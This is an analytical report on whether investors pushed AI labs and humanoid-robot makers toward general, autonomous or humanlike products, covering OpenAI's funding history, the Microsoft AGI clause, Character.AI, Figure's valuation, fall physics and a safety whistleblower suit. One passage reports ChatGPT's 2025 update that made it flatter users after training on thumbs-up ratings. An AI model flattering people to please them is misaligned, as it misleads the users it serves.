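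Most of the capital spending went on computing, however, which SpaceX can use for many purposes. In May 2026 it agreed to rent a large part of its capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If the deal runs for a full year, it will bring in almost five times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. SpaceX described itself as a future seller of autonomous agents, but it was building something closer to a computer rental business. Cape Fear Advisors found no sales force for business software in the filing and no capital set aside for it, although business software was supposed to be 80% of the market.

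The spending is also hard to attribute to the pitch, because SpaceX and xAI had spent the $12.7 billion before SpaceX filed its prospectus. SpaceX may just have described an existing plan in the most attractive terms. Earlier private investors could still have influenced that plan.

Anthropic's statement about closing the loop may be the most binding of all. Once a company has told shareholders that it will lose to its rivals without AI that improves AI, the shareholders can ask about its progress every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other steps in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the rest of the industry does too. The founders control enough votes to overrule impatient shareholders. But if they decided that automated AI research had become too dangerous to continue, they would have to announce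 that Anthropic was giving up something it had called essential to the business's survival, and the share price would probably fall the same day.

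## How did funding affect what language-model companies built?

OpenAI says it built its first product to raise more money, which makes this the clearest known case of investors affecting what a language-model company built. But OpenAI was aiming for general AI before it had any investors, and the funding terms described below do not require a more general or more autonomous system.

### OpenAI's money and its products

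| Year | Money and structure | Products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Starts as a non-profit | None |
| 2018 | Adopts a charter aimed at AGI | None |
| 2019 | Adds a for-profit arm with capped returns; raises over $100m, then $1bn from Microsoft | None |
| 2020 | – | Paid access to GPT-3, a model that writes text |
| 2022 | – | ChatGPT |
| 2023 | $10bn partnership with Microsoft | Subscriptions and a business version of ChatGPT |
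| 2024 | $6.6bn at a $157bn valuation | Models that reason before answering |
| 2025 | Up to $40bn from SoftBank and co-investors; for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation | An agent that operates a web browser |
| 2026 | $122bn at an $852bn valuation; files confidentially to sell shares to the public | Advertising in ChatGPT |

OpenAI relied on donations in its first years. According to OpenAI's *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024), it raised $137 million in cash, plus free or discounted computing, and thought progress depended more on researchers' ideas than on supercomputers. Then it found that the most advanced systems kept needing more computing power. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, roughly 70 times the cash donations it had raised.

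That year OpenAI created a for-profit arm controlled by the non-profit. Under the terms in OpenAI's *OpenAI LP* (2019), the first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Investors also had to agree that the company's mission came before their returns.

At that point OpenAI still planned to develop new technology, "not commercial products". According to the statements Merchant collected, OpenAI said when Microsoft invested in July 2019 that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus. It said it would license some of its technology instead. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI.

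OpenAI changed its focus within about a year. In 2024, it wrote that to raise more capital, it had needed to show by 2020 that its technology could earn money before AGI arrived, and so "we built our first product." It was then arguing for a structure that investors would like better, so it had a reason to stress how much it needed them. But its 2019 statements support the account, since they show that it had not wanted to build a product.

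Investors pushed OpenAI to earn revenue, but it didn't have to make its model more general to do that, because it had been training general text models since 2018. *Pathways to AGI* adds that OpenAI cited safety as a reason for selling access to GPT-3 without letting anyone download it, because misuse is much harder to respond to once other people have copies. Keeping control of the model also let OpenAI charge for use, so we can't tell from this decision whether safety or revenue mattered more.

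### What investors asked for in return

Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company had not finished changing its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

The Japanese technology investor SoftBank set a similar condition. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal worth up to $40 billion at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April 2025, then up to $30 billion more if it restructured by about the end of the year, or $10 billion more if it did not. Half of the $40 billion therefore depended on the restructuring. OpenAI completed it in October, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders'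 returns. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

SoftBank explained its investment in OpenAI by calling the company the partner closest to achieving AGI. This is direct evidence that the promise of general AI attracted at least one very large investor. But the condition SoftBank attached to its investment was about shares and profits, and OpenAI could have met it without changing any product.

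OpenAI's restructuring may have changed what investors hoped for by replacing capped returns with ordinary shares. Later investors' returns had been capped at much less than 100 times their investment. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that these caps were in single digits. An investor whose return is capped at five times the investment makes as much from a fivefold success as from a hundredfold one, and so has little reason to prefer a long shot at enormous success. Ordinary shares have no cap, which makes the long shot more attractive.

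The only evidence linking this change to any product is timing, and it is weak because OpenAI released its browser agent in January 2025, nine months before it finished restructuring. The caps may already have been loosening, though. The same post cites reports from 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged that plan.

### The $100 billion definition of AGI

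Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were supposed to end if OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed to agree on what AGI was. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

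In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a profit test for AGI. Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to under caps on their returns, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a two-part test in which the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, so a narrow drug-design program that earned $100 billion would fail.

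The profit test protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would decide too early, according to Fortune (2025). *Pathways to AGI* argues that the profit threshold made it rational never to declare AGI, whatever the models could do. Never declaring AGI suited Microsoft better than OpenAI, because a declaration would have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations.

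In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, according to OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025). On 27 April 2026 the companies stopped tying these payments to AGI. According to OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right, although OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

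The clause probably had little effect on what OpenAI built. The company was losing money and did not expect a yearly profit until 2029, so a $100 billion test was too distant to guide its next product. The clause did give both companies a financial interest in what counts as AGI, which is a reason to be wary of their statements on the subject.

### Why OpenAI built chat, agents and advertising

Investors don't seem to have prompted OpenAI to release ChatGPT. Merchant says its success surprised both OpenAI and its partners, and a board member, Helen Toner, later revealed that the board learned of the release on Twitter. OpenAI offered the chatbot free and asked users for feedback. The $10 billion partnership with Microsoft came two months later, after the product became a hit. This order of events supports the rival explanation, that companies build general systems because people want to use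 them.

OpenAI wanted to build agents years before it had investors. Its technical goals in 2016 included a household robot and an agent that could play a wide variety of games, and its 2018 charter made high autonomy part of the definition of AGI. The company later presented this ambition to investors. In July 2024, three months before the $6.6 billion funding round, it announced a five-level scale of progress that it planned to share with them. The scale ranged from chatbots to AI that could do the work of an entire organisation. The only evidence that the round led to the browser agent OpenAI released in January 2025 is the timing, and the company's older goals explain the agent at least as well.

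Users' reactions explain more about ChatGPT's personality than funding does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot flatter people, then withdrew it within days. The company later said that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened its protection against flattery. The case fits Drexler's warning about AI that pleases the people it harms well. The update's only connection to SoftBank's first payment is that both happened in April.

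There is less evidence about companion features. *Pathways to AGI* suggests that OpenAI's dismissal of a product-policy executive was connected to plans for an "adult mode". OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissal, and the paper has no evidence that investors wanted the feature.

The evidence of financial pressure is stronger for advertising. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to show it could earn enough to justify its $852 billion valuation, and responded with an $8 subscription and ads. But OpenAI reached that valuation in March 2026, after it had announced its advertising plans on 16 January and begun testing ads on 9 February (PPC Land, 2026). If investors were pressing for revenue, they had started at an earlier valuation. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, which implies that OpenAI was then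 worth about $500 billion.

OpenAI's costs are another possible reason. PPC Land reports that the company was projecting losses of $14 billion, while its ads had reached just over $100 million in annualised revenue. A company with losses that large would need more revenue even if its investors were patient.

Ads could encourage humanlike design, though they do not require a more general or autonomous system. A subscriber pays the same fee however long they use the chatbot. But OpenAI at first charged advertisers $60 per thousand views, so it earns more from ads when people keep talking. That gives it a reason to make the chatbot more engaging, perhaps by making it friendlier or more flattering. Wheatley reports a projection that ads will be OpenAI's largest source of revenue by the end of the decade, so this incentive is likely to grow.

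OpenAI also still needs investors. It filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. That month Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September Altman instead said that concern about AI safety made it a bad time to go public, and added that "we don't feel pressure on that", as Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

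Both reasons could be true. But by December OpenAI had cut the amount it wanted to raise in a new private round from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors had shown less interest than OpenAI expected. A company in that position will find it harder to ignore what investors want.

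### Did AGI take the place of a business plan?

In 2019 Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he said he was serious.

Merchant, writing for AI Now, argues that the promise of AGI served as a business plan, giving investors, researchers and journalists a reason to support a company with nothing to sell. After ChatGPT became popular, that promise also helped OpenAI sell software to managers who hoped to save on labour.

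Merchant's main evidence is a timeline. OpenAI published its AGI charter in April 2018, two months after announcing that Musk was leaving the board and that it was seeking more funders. It put AGI in the headline again when Microsoft invested in 2019. But Merchant also notes that OpenAI did not mention AGI when it announced the much larger Microsoft partnership of January 2023. OpenAI has spent much of its history raising money or preparing to, so many of its statements about AGI would fall near a funding round by chance. A fairer test would compare how often OpenAI mentioned AGI in months with and without fundraising.

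Gordon Fletcher and Saomai Vu Khan suggest in *Pathways to AGI* that early funding moved OpenAI from open research towards systems it could control and charge for. They label this a hypothesis in a chapter called "Speculations". A later chapter repeats the idea more confidently, but relies on the order of public events as evidence.

They also think commercial success may have slowed OpenAI's progress towards AGI, because a product with 100 million users brings lawsuits, regulators and reputational risks that a research lab can mostly avoid. If they are right, investors' money made OpenAI more commercial and possibly less focused on general AI, contrary to the usual criticism of investors.

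In this account, the harm to safety comes mainly from haste. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to study how to keep highly capable AI under control and dissolved it within a year. *Pathways to AGI* says the team's leaders blamed pressure to release products. Axios also mentioned reports of a clash between product and safety teams when three senior people left in 2024, though OpenAI disputes that it gave safety a lower priority. A company rushing to release a narrow tool could have the same problem.

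### Adept, Inflection and Character.AI

Other start-ups raised large sums for agents or humanlike companions and then struggled to stay independent. Adept, which former OpenAI and Google researchers started in 2022, raised about $415 million to build an agent that could use ordinary office software. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its staff. Adept said that its original plan, to build both general intelligence and an agent for businesses, would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money for its models. The difficulty of funding a general model led Adept to narrow its plans.

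Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, a month after it released Pi, a chatbot with a warm and supportive personality. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, reportedly paying about $650 million. The rest of the company turned to business customers.

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on a chatbot at Google. *Pathways to AGI* says Google held the chatbot back because of worries about safety and the company's reputation. They left to start Character.AI, which investors valued at $1 billion in March 2023. In August 2024, Google rehired them and licensed Character.AI's technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion.

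Character.AI is a clear example of selection, because its founders already wanted to release a humanlike chatbot before any venture firm backed them. Investors made the release possible. Pressure to restrict the product later came from families who sued the company over harm to their children, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

### Companies that restricted a product

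In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It made the model's weights public on 4 November, so other people can now run and alter the model without Moonshot's supervision. Removing dangerous knowledge before release is one of the few precautions that might still work once the weights are public.

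The change doesn't seem to have ruined the product. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index of progress. Moonshot's next funding round will be a better test of whether investors mind the change.

Investors did not seem to mind when OpenAI declined in February 2019 to release its full GPT-2 text model because of the danger of misuse. OpenAI raised more than $100 million later that year, and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Merchant says the warning about misuse brought OpenAI more attention than anything since its launch, so caution may even have helped it raise money.

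In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused. According to *Pathways to AGI*, it then lost government and defence business, while Claude rose to the top of the App Store. Investors still paid a high price for Anthropic's shares when it went public nine months later, but its revenue had grown so fast in the meantime that we can't tell whether they would have paid more without the restriction on use. Anthropic also limited only how a customer could use its models and left the models just as general.

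### Pressure, selection or undetermined?

| Case | Best explanation | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI starts selling products (2020) | Pressure | It says it needed revenue to raise more capital |
| OpenAI restructures (2025) | Pressure, on structure only | $20bn of the SoftBank deal depended on it |
| OpenAI sells advertising (2026) | Pressure, less certain | Wheatley reports pressure over the valuation, but large losses could also explain it |
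| OpenAI pursues general, autonomous AI | Selection | It set these goals before it had investors |
| Adept's agent, Character.AI's companions | Selection | Investors funded what the founders already wanted to build |
| Inflection's warm personality | Undetermined | It had investors before it released Pi, and their influence on the design is unclear |
| ChatGPT and its flattering update | Undetermined | OpenAI wanted feedback, then trained on users' ratings |
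| Release of OpenAI's browser agent | Undetermined | Only timing links it to a funding round |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack material | Undetermined | It acted to limit misuse, and investors' views are unknown |

In the cases where investors put pressure on companies, they wanted revenue or ordinary shares. The ambition to build general or autonomous AI came from the founders they chose to fund. The evidence here therefore gives little support to the third link in the claim, that companies change their designs because of the premium, if this means that investors persuaded a company to give up a narrower plan.

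The evidence for selection is also incomplete, because all of these companies raised money. To show that investors shifted the industry towards general AI, we would need evidence that they turned down comparable founders who wanted to build narrow tools.

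## Did investors favour humanoid robots, and how does that design affect safety?

In September 2025 investors valued Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, at $39 billion, when it had shipped about 150 robots. FANUC, a Japanese company whose robot arms are used in factories around the world, has revenue of about $5.5 billion a year and has been worth about $36 billion on the stock market.

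Investors have paid very high prices for some humanoid makers, but it is less clear whether they were paying for the human shape or for the promise of one robot that can do almost any physical job. The difference matters for safety because a robot that balances on two legs is much harder to stop safely than one on a stable wheeled base.

### What investors paid

| Company | Product | Date of price | Valuation | Size of the business |
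| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure | Humanoids on legs | September 2025 | $39bn | About 150 robots shipped |
| Agility | Humanoids on legs | June 2026 | $2.5bn | $1.8m revenue in 2025 |
| Humanoid | Humanoids on wheels | July 2026 | $1.35bn | 34,000 pre-orders claimed |
| Physical Intelligence | General software for robots | November 2025 | $5.6bn | Not published |
| Agile Robots | Industrial robots | September 2021 | About $1bn | Over 20,000 systems in use by late 2025 |

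Agility makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. In June 2026 it agreed to merge with a listed shell company, a quick way to go public. The deal values Agility at $2.5 billion before new investment, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that worked on it. That is about 1,400 times Agility's 2025 revenue, while FANUC is valued at about 6.5 times its revenue.

Agility's multiple of 1,400 mostly reflects how little it has sold so far. With the same robots and plans but revenue of $3.6 million, the multiple would have been 700. A more useful measure is how much a company would have to sell to justify its valuation. At FANUC's multiple, Figure would need $6 billion in yearly revenue to be worth $39 billion. For its investors to earn 20% a year for ten years, it would need about $37 billion in yearly revenue by the end of that period.

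If Figure leased its robots for $1,000 a month each, it would need about 3.1 million of them on lease. Its factory could build about 40,000 a year at full rate, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), so making that many would take 77 years. Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, an interview with the company's founder, describes a plan to reach a million a year, which would cut the time to about three years. The interview also puts human labour at about half of the world's economic output. Agility's management makes a similar but smaller claim, estimating its American market at about $1 trillion, according to OODA Loop. That is so far above present robot sales that the estimate probably includes wages.

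Comparing Figure with Agility is more informative than comparing either with FANUC, because both make robots with two arms and two legs. Figure's valuation is about 16 times Agility's, and the human shape can't explain that gap. Generality might, since Agility is aiming at factories and warehouses, while Figure promises robots that work in homes as well. Investors have also paid high prices for general robots without a human body. Physical Intelligence, which develops software to control many kinds of robot, was valued at $5.6 billion by November 2025, according to The Rundown Robotics, and Generalist AI reached $2 billion.

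This is some evidence that investors pay a premium for generality in robotics, but it comes from a handful of companies, and Adcock's talent for raising money could explain much of the premium. The industrial comparison is also weaker than it looks. Agile Robots had more than 20,000 systems in use by late 2025, but its last disclosed valuation dates from 2021, according to Sacra, before the rush into humanoids. The company was in talks about a new round in mid-2026, and the valuation in that round would allow a fairer comparison.

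### Who set Figure's price?

Figure's valuation rose 15-fold between early 2024 and September 2025. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Forbes profile, reports that the terms of the funding round set aside $1.2 billion for two little-known venture firms, Parkway Venture Capital and Align Ventures. Neither had enough money to cover its portion, so they pooled money from other investors in funds that bought only Figure shares. Align accepted investments as small as $100,000. People who invest through such a fund usually learn less about a company than a large venture firm would. But Nvidia, Qualcomm and Salesforce also bought shares, so inexperienced investors can't fully explain the rise in valuation.

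One of the main grounds for the valuation was two fleets of robots that customers had not yet deployed, one at the carmaker BMW and one at the delivery company UPS. Investors had reason to be careful about the BMW fleet. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, had already asked in Fortune that April whether Adcock was exaggerating the work there. Adcock had described a fleet doing a whole operation, but 周 recounts that one robot was working and a second took over while the first charged.

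BMW confirmed that Figure's robots helped to build tens of thousands of cars and moved about 90,000 parts. But when Figure released a video of four robots at the factory in June 2026, BMW said that only one of them had done the job. Investors agreed to the $39 billion valuation five months after the Fortune article, so public doubts about the robots' current performance did not deter them. They may have cared much more about what the robots would do in ten years.

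In October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion in Figure, according to *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (The News International, 2026). *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B* (Blake, 2026) gives the pre-money valuation as $38 billion, no higher than Figure's valuation a year earlier. 周 says Figure was extending its 2025 round, which would explain the unchanged valuation, and that a director expects a much higher one in the next round.

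Nvidia also has a reason to invest as a chip supplier, as it does with AI labs. Figure had raised only $1.9 billion when it committed $3.5 billion to the cloud company Nscale for computing (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*). Nscale plans to use Nvidia's chips to provide that computing.

### Wheels, weapons and a warning from China

Investors will fund humanoid robots that have wheels instead of legs. Humanoid, a London company, raised $152 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1.35 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the engineering company Bosch will build Humanoid's wheeled robots in large numbers and that Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders. Customers can often cancel pre-orders,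 but Bosch would have little reason to prepare for mass production if it expected no sales.

Agility's valuation is less than twice Humanoid's, and Agility is the more established company. It had raised more than $640 million, and investors had already valued it at about $2.12 billion in March 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). If investors pay a premium for legs, it is too small to see in these two valuations. A founder can apparently attract investors with a robot that has a humanlike upper body but not the legs that would make it prone to falling.

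A founder can also start with a robot that does a narrow job and describe it as the first step towards a general one. Maven Robotics raised $100 million in September 2026 for a robot that begins by stacking mixed boxes on pallets. In their announcement, the investors call it "the first general-purpose robotics system" (Wamda, *Shorooq, Presight join Maven Robotics’ $100 million Series A*, 2026). Maven plans to expand from pallets into other materials handling. Even with the general-purpose label, it can test the robot on each new task before selling it for that task, as long as it adds tasks one at a time.

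Defence robotics companies raise early rounds at about twice the valuation of other robotics companies. A drone that follows vehicles has a narrow job and looks nothing like a person, so investors are paying for something besides generality and human likeness. Large government contracts are a likely reason. Military drones can be highly autonomous, though, so the higher valuations are still consistent with investors paying more for autonomy.

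In November 2025 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that a bubble could form in humanoid robots. It counted more than 150 Chinese companies making the robots, many with very similar products. This resembles the big market delusion, in which each company's backers expect it to win. But the Chinese government has made AI for robots a national priority, so some of those companies may be following public policy more than private investors' preferences.

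### The case for a human shape, and Brooks's case against it

Customers could want humanoids even if investors had no preference. Adcock told TIME that "the world was built for humans", so a robot that moves like a person could do a huge range of tasks without anyone rebuilding the workplace. A humanoid can in principle climb stairs, reach shelves and use the same drill as a human coworker. A factory that buys a special machine for each of these jobs has to pay for and find room for all of them.

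The human shape may also make a robot easier to train. People have recorded a huge amount of video of themselves cooking, cleaning and packing boxes, and a robot with similar arms and hands can learn from some of it. Nobody has comparable footage of a machine with three arms and suction cups.

These arguments are stronger for arms and hands than for legs. A robot on wheels can use a drill and learn from videos of human hands. Legs are useful on stairs and rough ground, but most factories and warehouses have flat floors.

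Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts the argument about hands as well. In a September 2025 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he wrote that "today's humanoid robots will not learn how to be dexterous" despite the money that investors are spending on their training. He argues that video shows what hands do but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match even though they can see it. Brooks expects successful future robots to have wheels and specialised hands, and thinks people will still call them humanoids. He has a commercial interest, since he also co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

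Figure's own tests partly support both sides. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the company said in September 2026 that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes where they had not trained. That is better than we would expect if robots learned nothing useful about handling objects from video. But if each chore had that chance of success independently, a robot would complete five in a row only about 6% of the time. Nobody outside the company has tested the robots in homes. If Brooks is right, the success rate should level off well below 100%, at least on chores that depend on touch, however much video Figure adds.

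### Why a walking robot is hard to stop

The emergency stop on a typical industrial robot arm bolted to the floor cuts power to its motors. The brakes in the joints need power to stay open, so they clamp shut and hold the arm in place. A wheeled robot with a low, wide base also brakes and stays upright, because its weight rests between its wheels. Both machines are safest with the power off, and the stop works even if the software has gone wrong.

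Cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall. Its weight sits high above two small feet, so its motors must constantly correct its balance. Without power, it collapses if its joints go limp and topples if they lock. Someone who presses the emergency stop because the robot is swinging an arm at a colleague may make it fall on that colleague.

If a robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kg toppled without bending from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor in a little over a second, with its head moving at about 25 km/h. The fall would release about 500 joules of energy, as much as a 25 kg bag of cement dropped from two metres.

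The energy of a fall depends heavily on the robot's height. A robot half as tall with the same proportions would weigh an eighth as much and fall half as far, so its fall would have a sixteenth of the energy, or about 31 joules. A small walking robot that falls harmlessly at a trade show is therefore poor evidence that an adult-sized one is safe. Builders can reduce the danger with lighter materials and padding.

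A two-kilowatt-hour battery stores over 14,000 times as much energy as the fall releases, and a walking robot needs motors that can release some of the battery's energy very quickly. When someone bumps into the robot, it has to throw out a leg within a fraction of a second to stay up, which a robot on a wide base doesn't need to do. Brooks worries about people standing where the leg lands, and advises them to keep at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot.

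Engineers could design a robot to crouch before it switches off when someone presses the stop button. This would work well if the robot had dropped a box, but less well if the fault was in the battery, the computer or a knee, because the robot needs all of them to crouch. Backup batteries and a second computer would help, but they would add weight. Blake reports that Nvidia is extending its Halos safety system to humanoids so that they can work in physical contact with people. Such software might prevent many dangerous movements, but it can't keep a robot standing when its legs lose power.

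A wheeled humanoid can still hurt people. Its arms can be as strong as a legged robot's, and if it balances on two wheels, it will also fall when it loses power. Whether a robot can stay upright without power matters more for safety than whether it has legs or wheels.

A fence removes most of the danger by keeping people out of the robot's reach. But places that are easy to fence, such as factories, tend to have flat floors where a wheeled robot would do. Legs are most useful in a house with stairs, where the robot would share the space with children. Brooks says he would not let a humanoid near his grandchildren, according to 周. Too few walking robots work among people for accident records to show whether legs are unsafe, so the argument against them is based on physics for now.

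### The missing safety standard

Safety standards specify which hazards manufacturers should address and how to show that they have done so. Existing international standards do not cover walking factory robots, according to a proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade association.

| Standard | Covers | Problem for a walking factory robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Doesn't deal with the risks of moving around |
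| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes machines that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Doesn't deal with industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance | Still a draft |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. It will apply to any industrial robot that needs active control to stay upright, on legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to *Robotics — Part 1*, a page from the Serbian standards body, ISS. A year later it had moved up one stage, to a draft under committee review, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. National standards bodies normally still have to vote on a later draft before ISO publishes the standard.

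Safety standards are more developed for stable robots than for robots that must balance. The United States already has a standard for industrial mobile robots, and ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a 2026 addition on the responsibilities of the businesses that use them. ISO is drafting an international equivalent that leaves out balancing robots. A factory's safety manager can therefore check a stable wheeled robot against rules that are more settled than those for a walking robot. This gives companies a commercial reason to choose wheels, whatever investors prefer.

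Even when ISO finishes the new standard, it won't cover robots in homes. It applies to workplaces that keep the public out, and DIN, the German standards body, lists household robots as an example of what it excludes. The older standard for personal care robots may cover them instead. Adcock said in November 2026 that he hoped a Figure robot could do hours of chores in any home within six months. He did not promise this, and he said Figure would sell the robot only after proving it safe and reliable.

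### The lawsuit by Figure's former safety head

Figure dismissed Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety, in September 2025. He sued on 21 November in a federal court in northern California, claiming that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his claims "falsehoods" that it will discredit in court. By early December 2026, none of his claims had gone to trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

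Gruendel alleges that Figure asked him to present a safety plan to two prospective investors, both of whom went on to fund the company. He claims that Figure then "gutted" the plan in the same month that the funding round closed (Newsio, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, 2025, a repost of a CNBC report). He says he warned executives that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

Gruendel also says that in tests in July 2025, one robot moved at superhuman speed and hit with 20 times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He says another malfunctioned beside an employee and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. These dangers come from strong arms and unreliable control, so putting the robot on wheels would not have removed them.

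According to Gizmodo's account of the complaint, Figure began work on an emergency stop to protect staff but largely abandoned it, and dropped another safety feature because someone disliked how it looked. Gruendel says that the day after the impact tests, an executive praised his work and told him he was getting a $10,000 raise. Payroll records could confirm the raise. If they do, Figure will have to explain how his performance became poor enough within about two months to justify dismissing him.

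If Gruendel is telling the truth, Figure changed its safety design while raising money, which is the kind of event that would support the third link in the claim. But he also says that the two investors liked the safety plan and that it contributed to their decision to invest. That would mean the investors favoured caution, and Figure cut back on safety after it had their money. The funding agreement might have prevented this if it had withheld some of the money until Figure carried out the plan.

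Another part of the complaint fits the critics' view better. Kalil reports in *'Skull-Cracking Force'* that Gruendel alleges Figure blocked safety measures because they would make the robot less impressive to investors. This allegation and the earlier one could both be true, since investors who read a safety plan may want different things from those who watch a demonstration video. Figure was also hurrying to get robots into homes, and wanting to reach customers first could have led it to block the same measures without any investor asking it to.

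Nothing in the suit suggests that investors persuaded Figure to make its robots humanlike. Adcock founded the company in 2022 to build humanoids, so investors selected a company that already had this design goal, as they did with Character.AI and its companions. Investor pressure could explain only the weaker safety measures. The safety plan that investors saw and the version that remained after the round closed should both be dated, so a court could check this allegation more easily than most of the others.

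## Would companies build general systems without investor pressure?

Companies would probably build general systems even without investor pressure. Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for AI largely out of their own profits, and all three build general models that can work as agents. This is evidence against a strong version of the critics' claim, that companies would mostly make narrow tools if investors didn't push for general ones. Investors could still have affected how soon general systems reached the public and what form they took.

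Investors are responsible for general AI only if they pushed for it and the other causes were too weak to produce it on their own.

### Do general models work better?

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described a language model it had trained partly on financial documents its analysts had collected over forty years. *BloombergGPT* argued that general models could not replace models made for one field. But Bloomberg also trained its model on general text because it wanted to use the model for a very wide range of tasks. Bloomberg was not a start-up looking for funding, so it seems to have wanted some generality for its own use.

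Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) still left the question in its title open. General models had beaten models with extra training for a single task in some tests but not in others. General models have since improved so much that many specialised products run on them.

Protein design is a harder test, because specialised biology models usually do this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one case, the model proposed how a small protein and its target might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that interaction. The results below come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

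| Test | General model | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab test: share of small proteins that attached to their target | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Computer test: share of designs that kept a required feature and shape | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |

The general model lost the first comparison and won the second, but neither comparison is quite fair. In the lab test, specialised models turned GPT-6.2's shapes into sequences of chemical building blocks and selected which designs to make, so the 35 successes out of 322 are partly due to them. The 19% figure comes from a separate experiment. In the computer test, GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and nobody has yet confirmed the unreleased model's designs in a lab.

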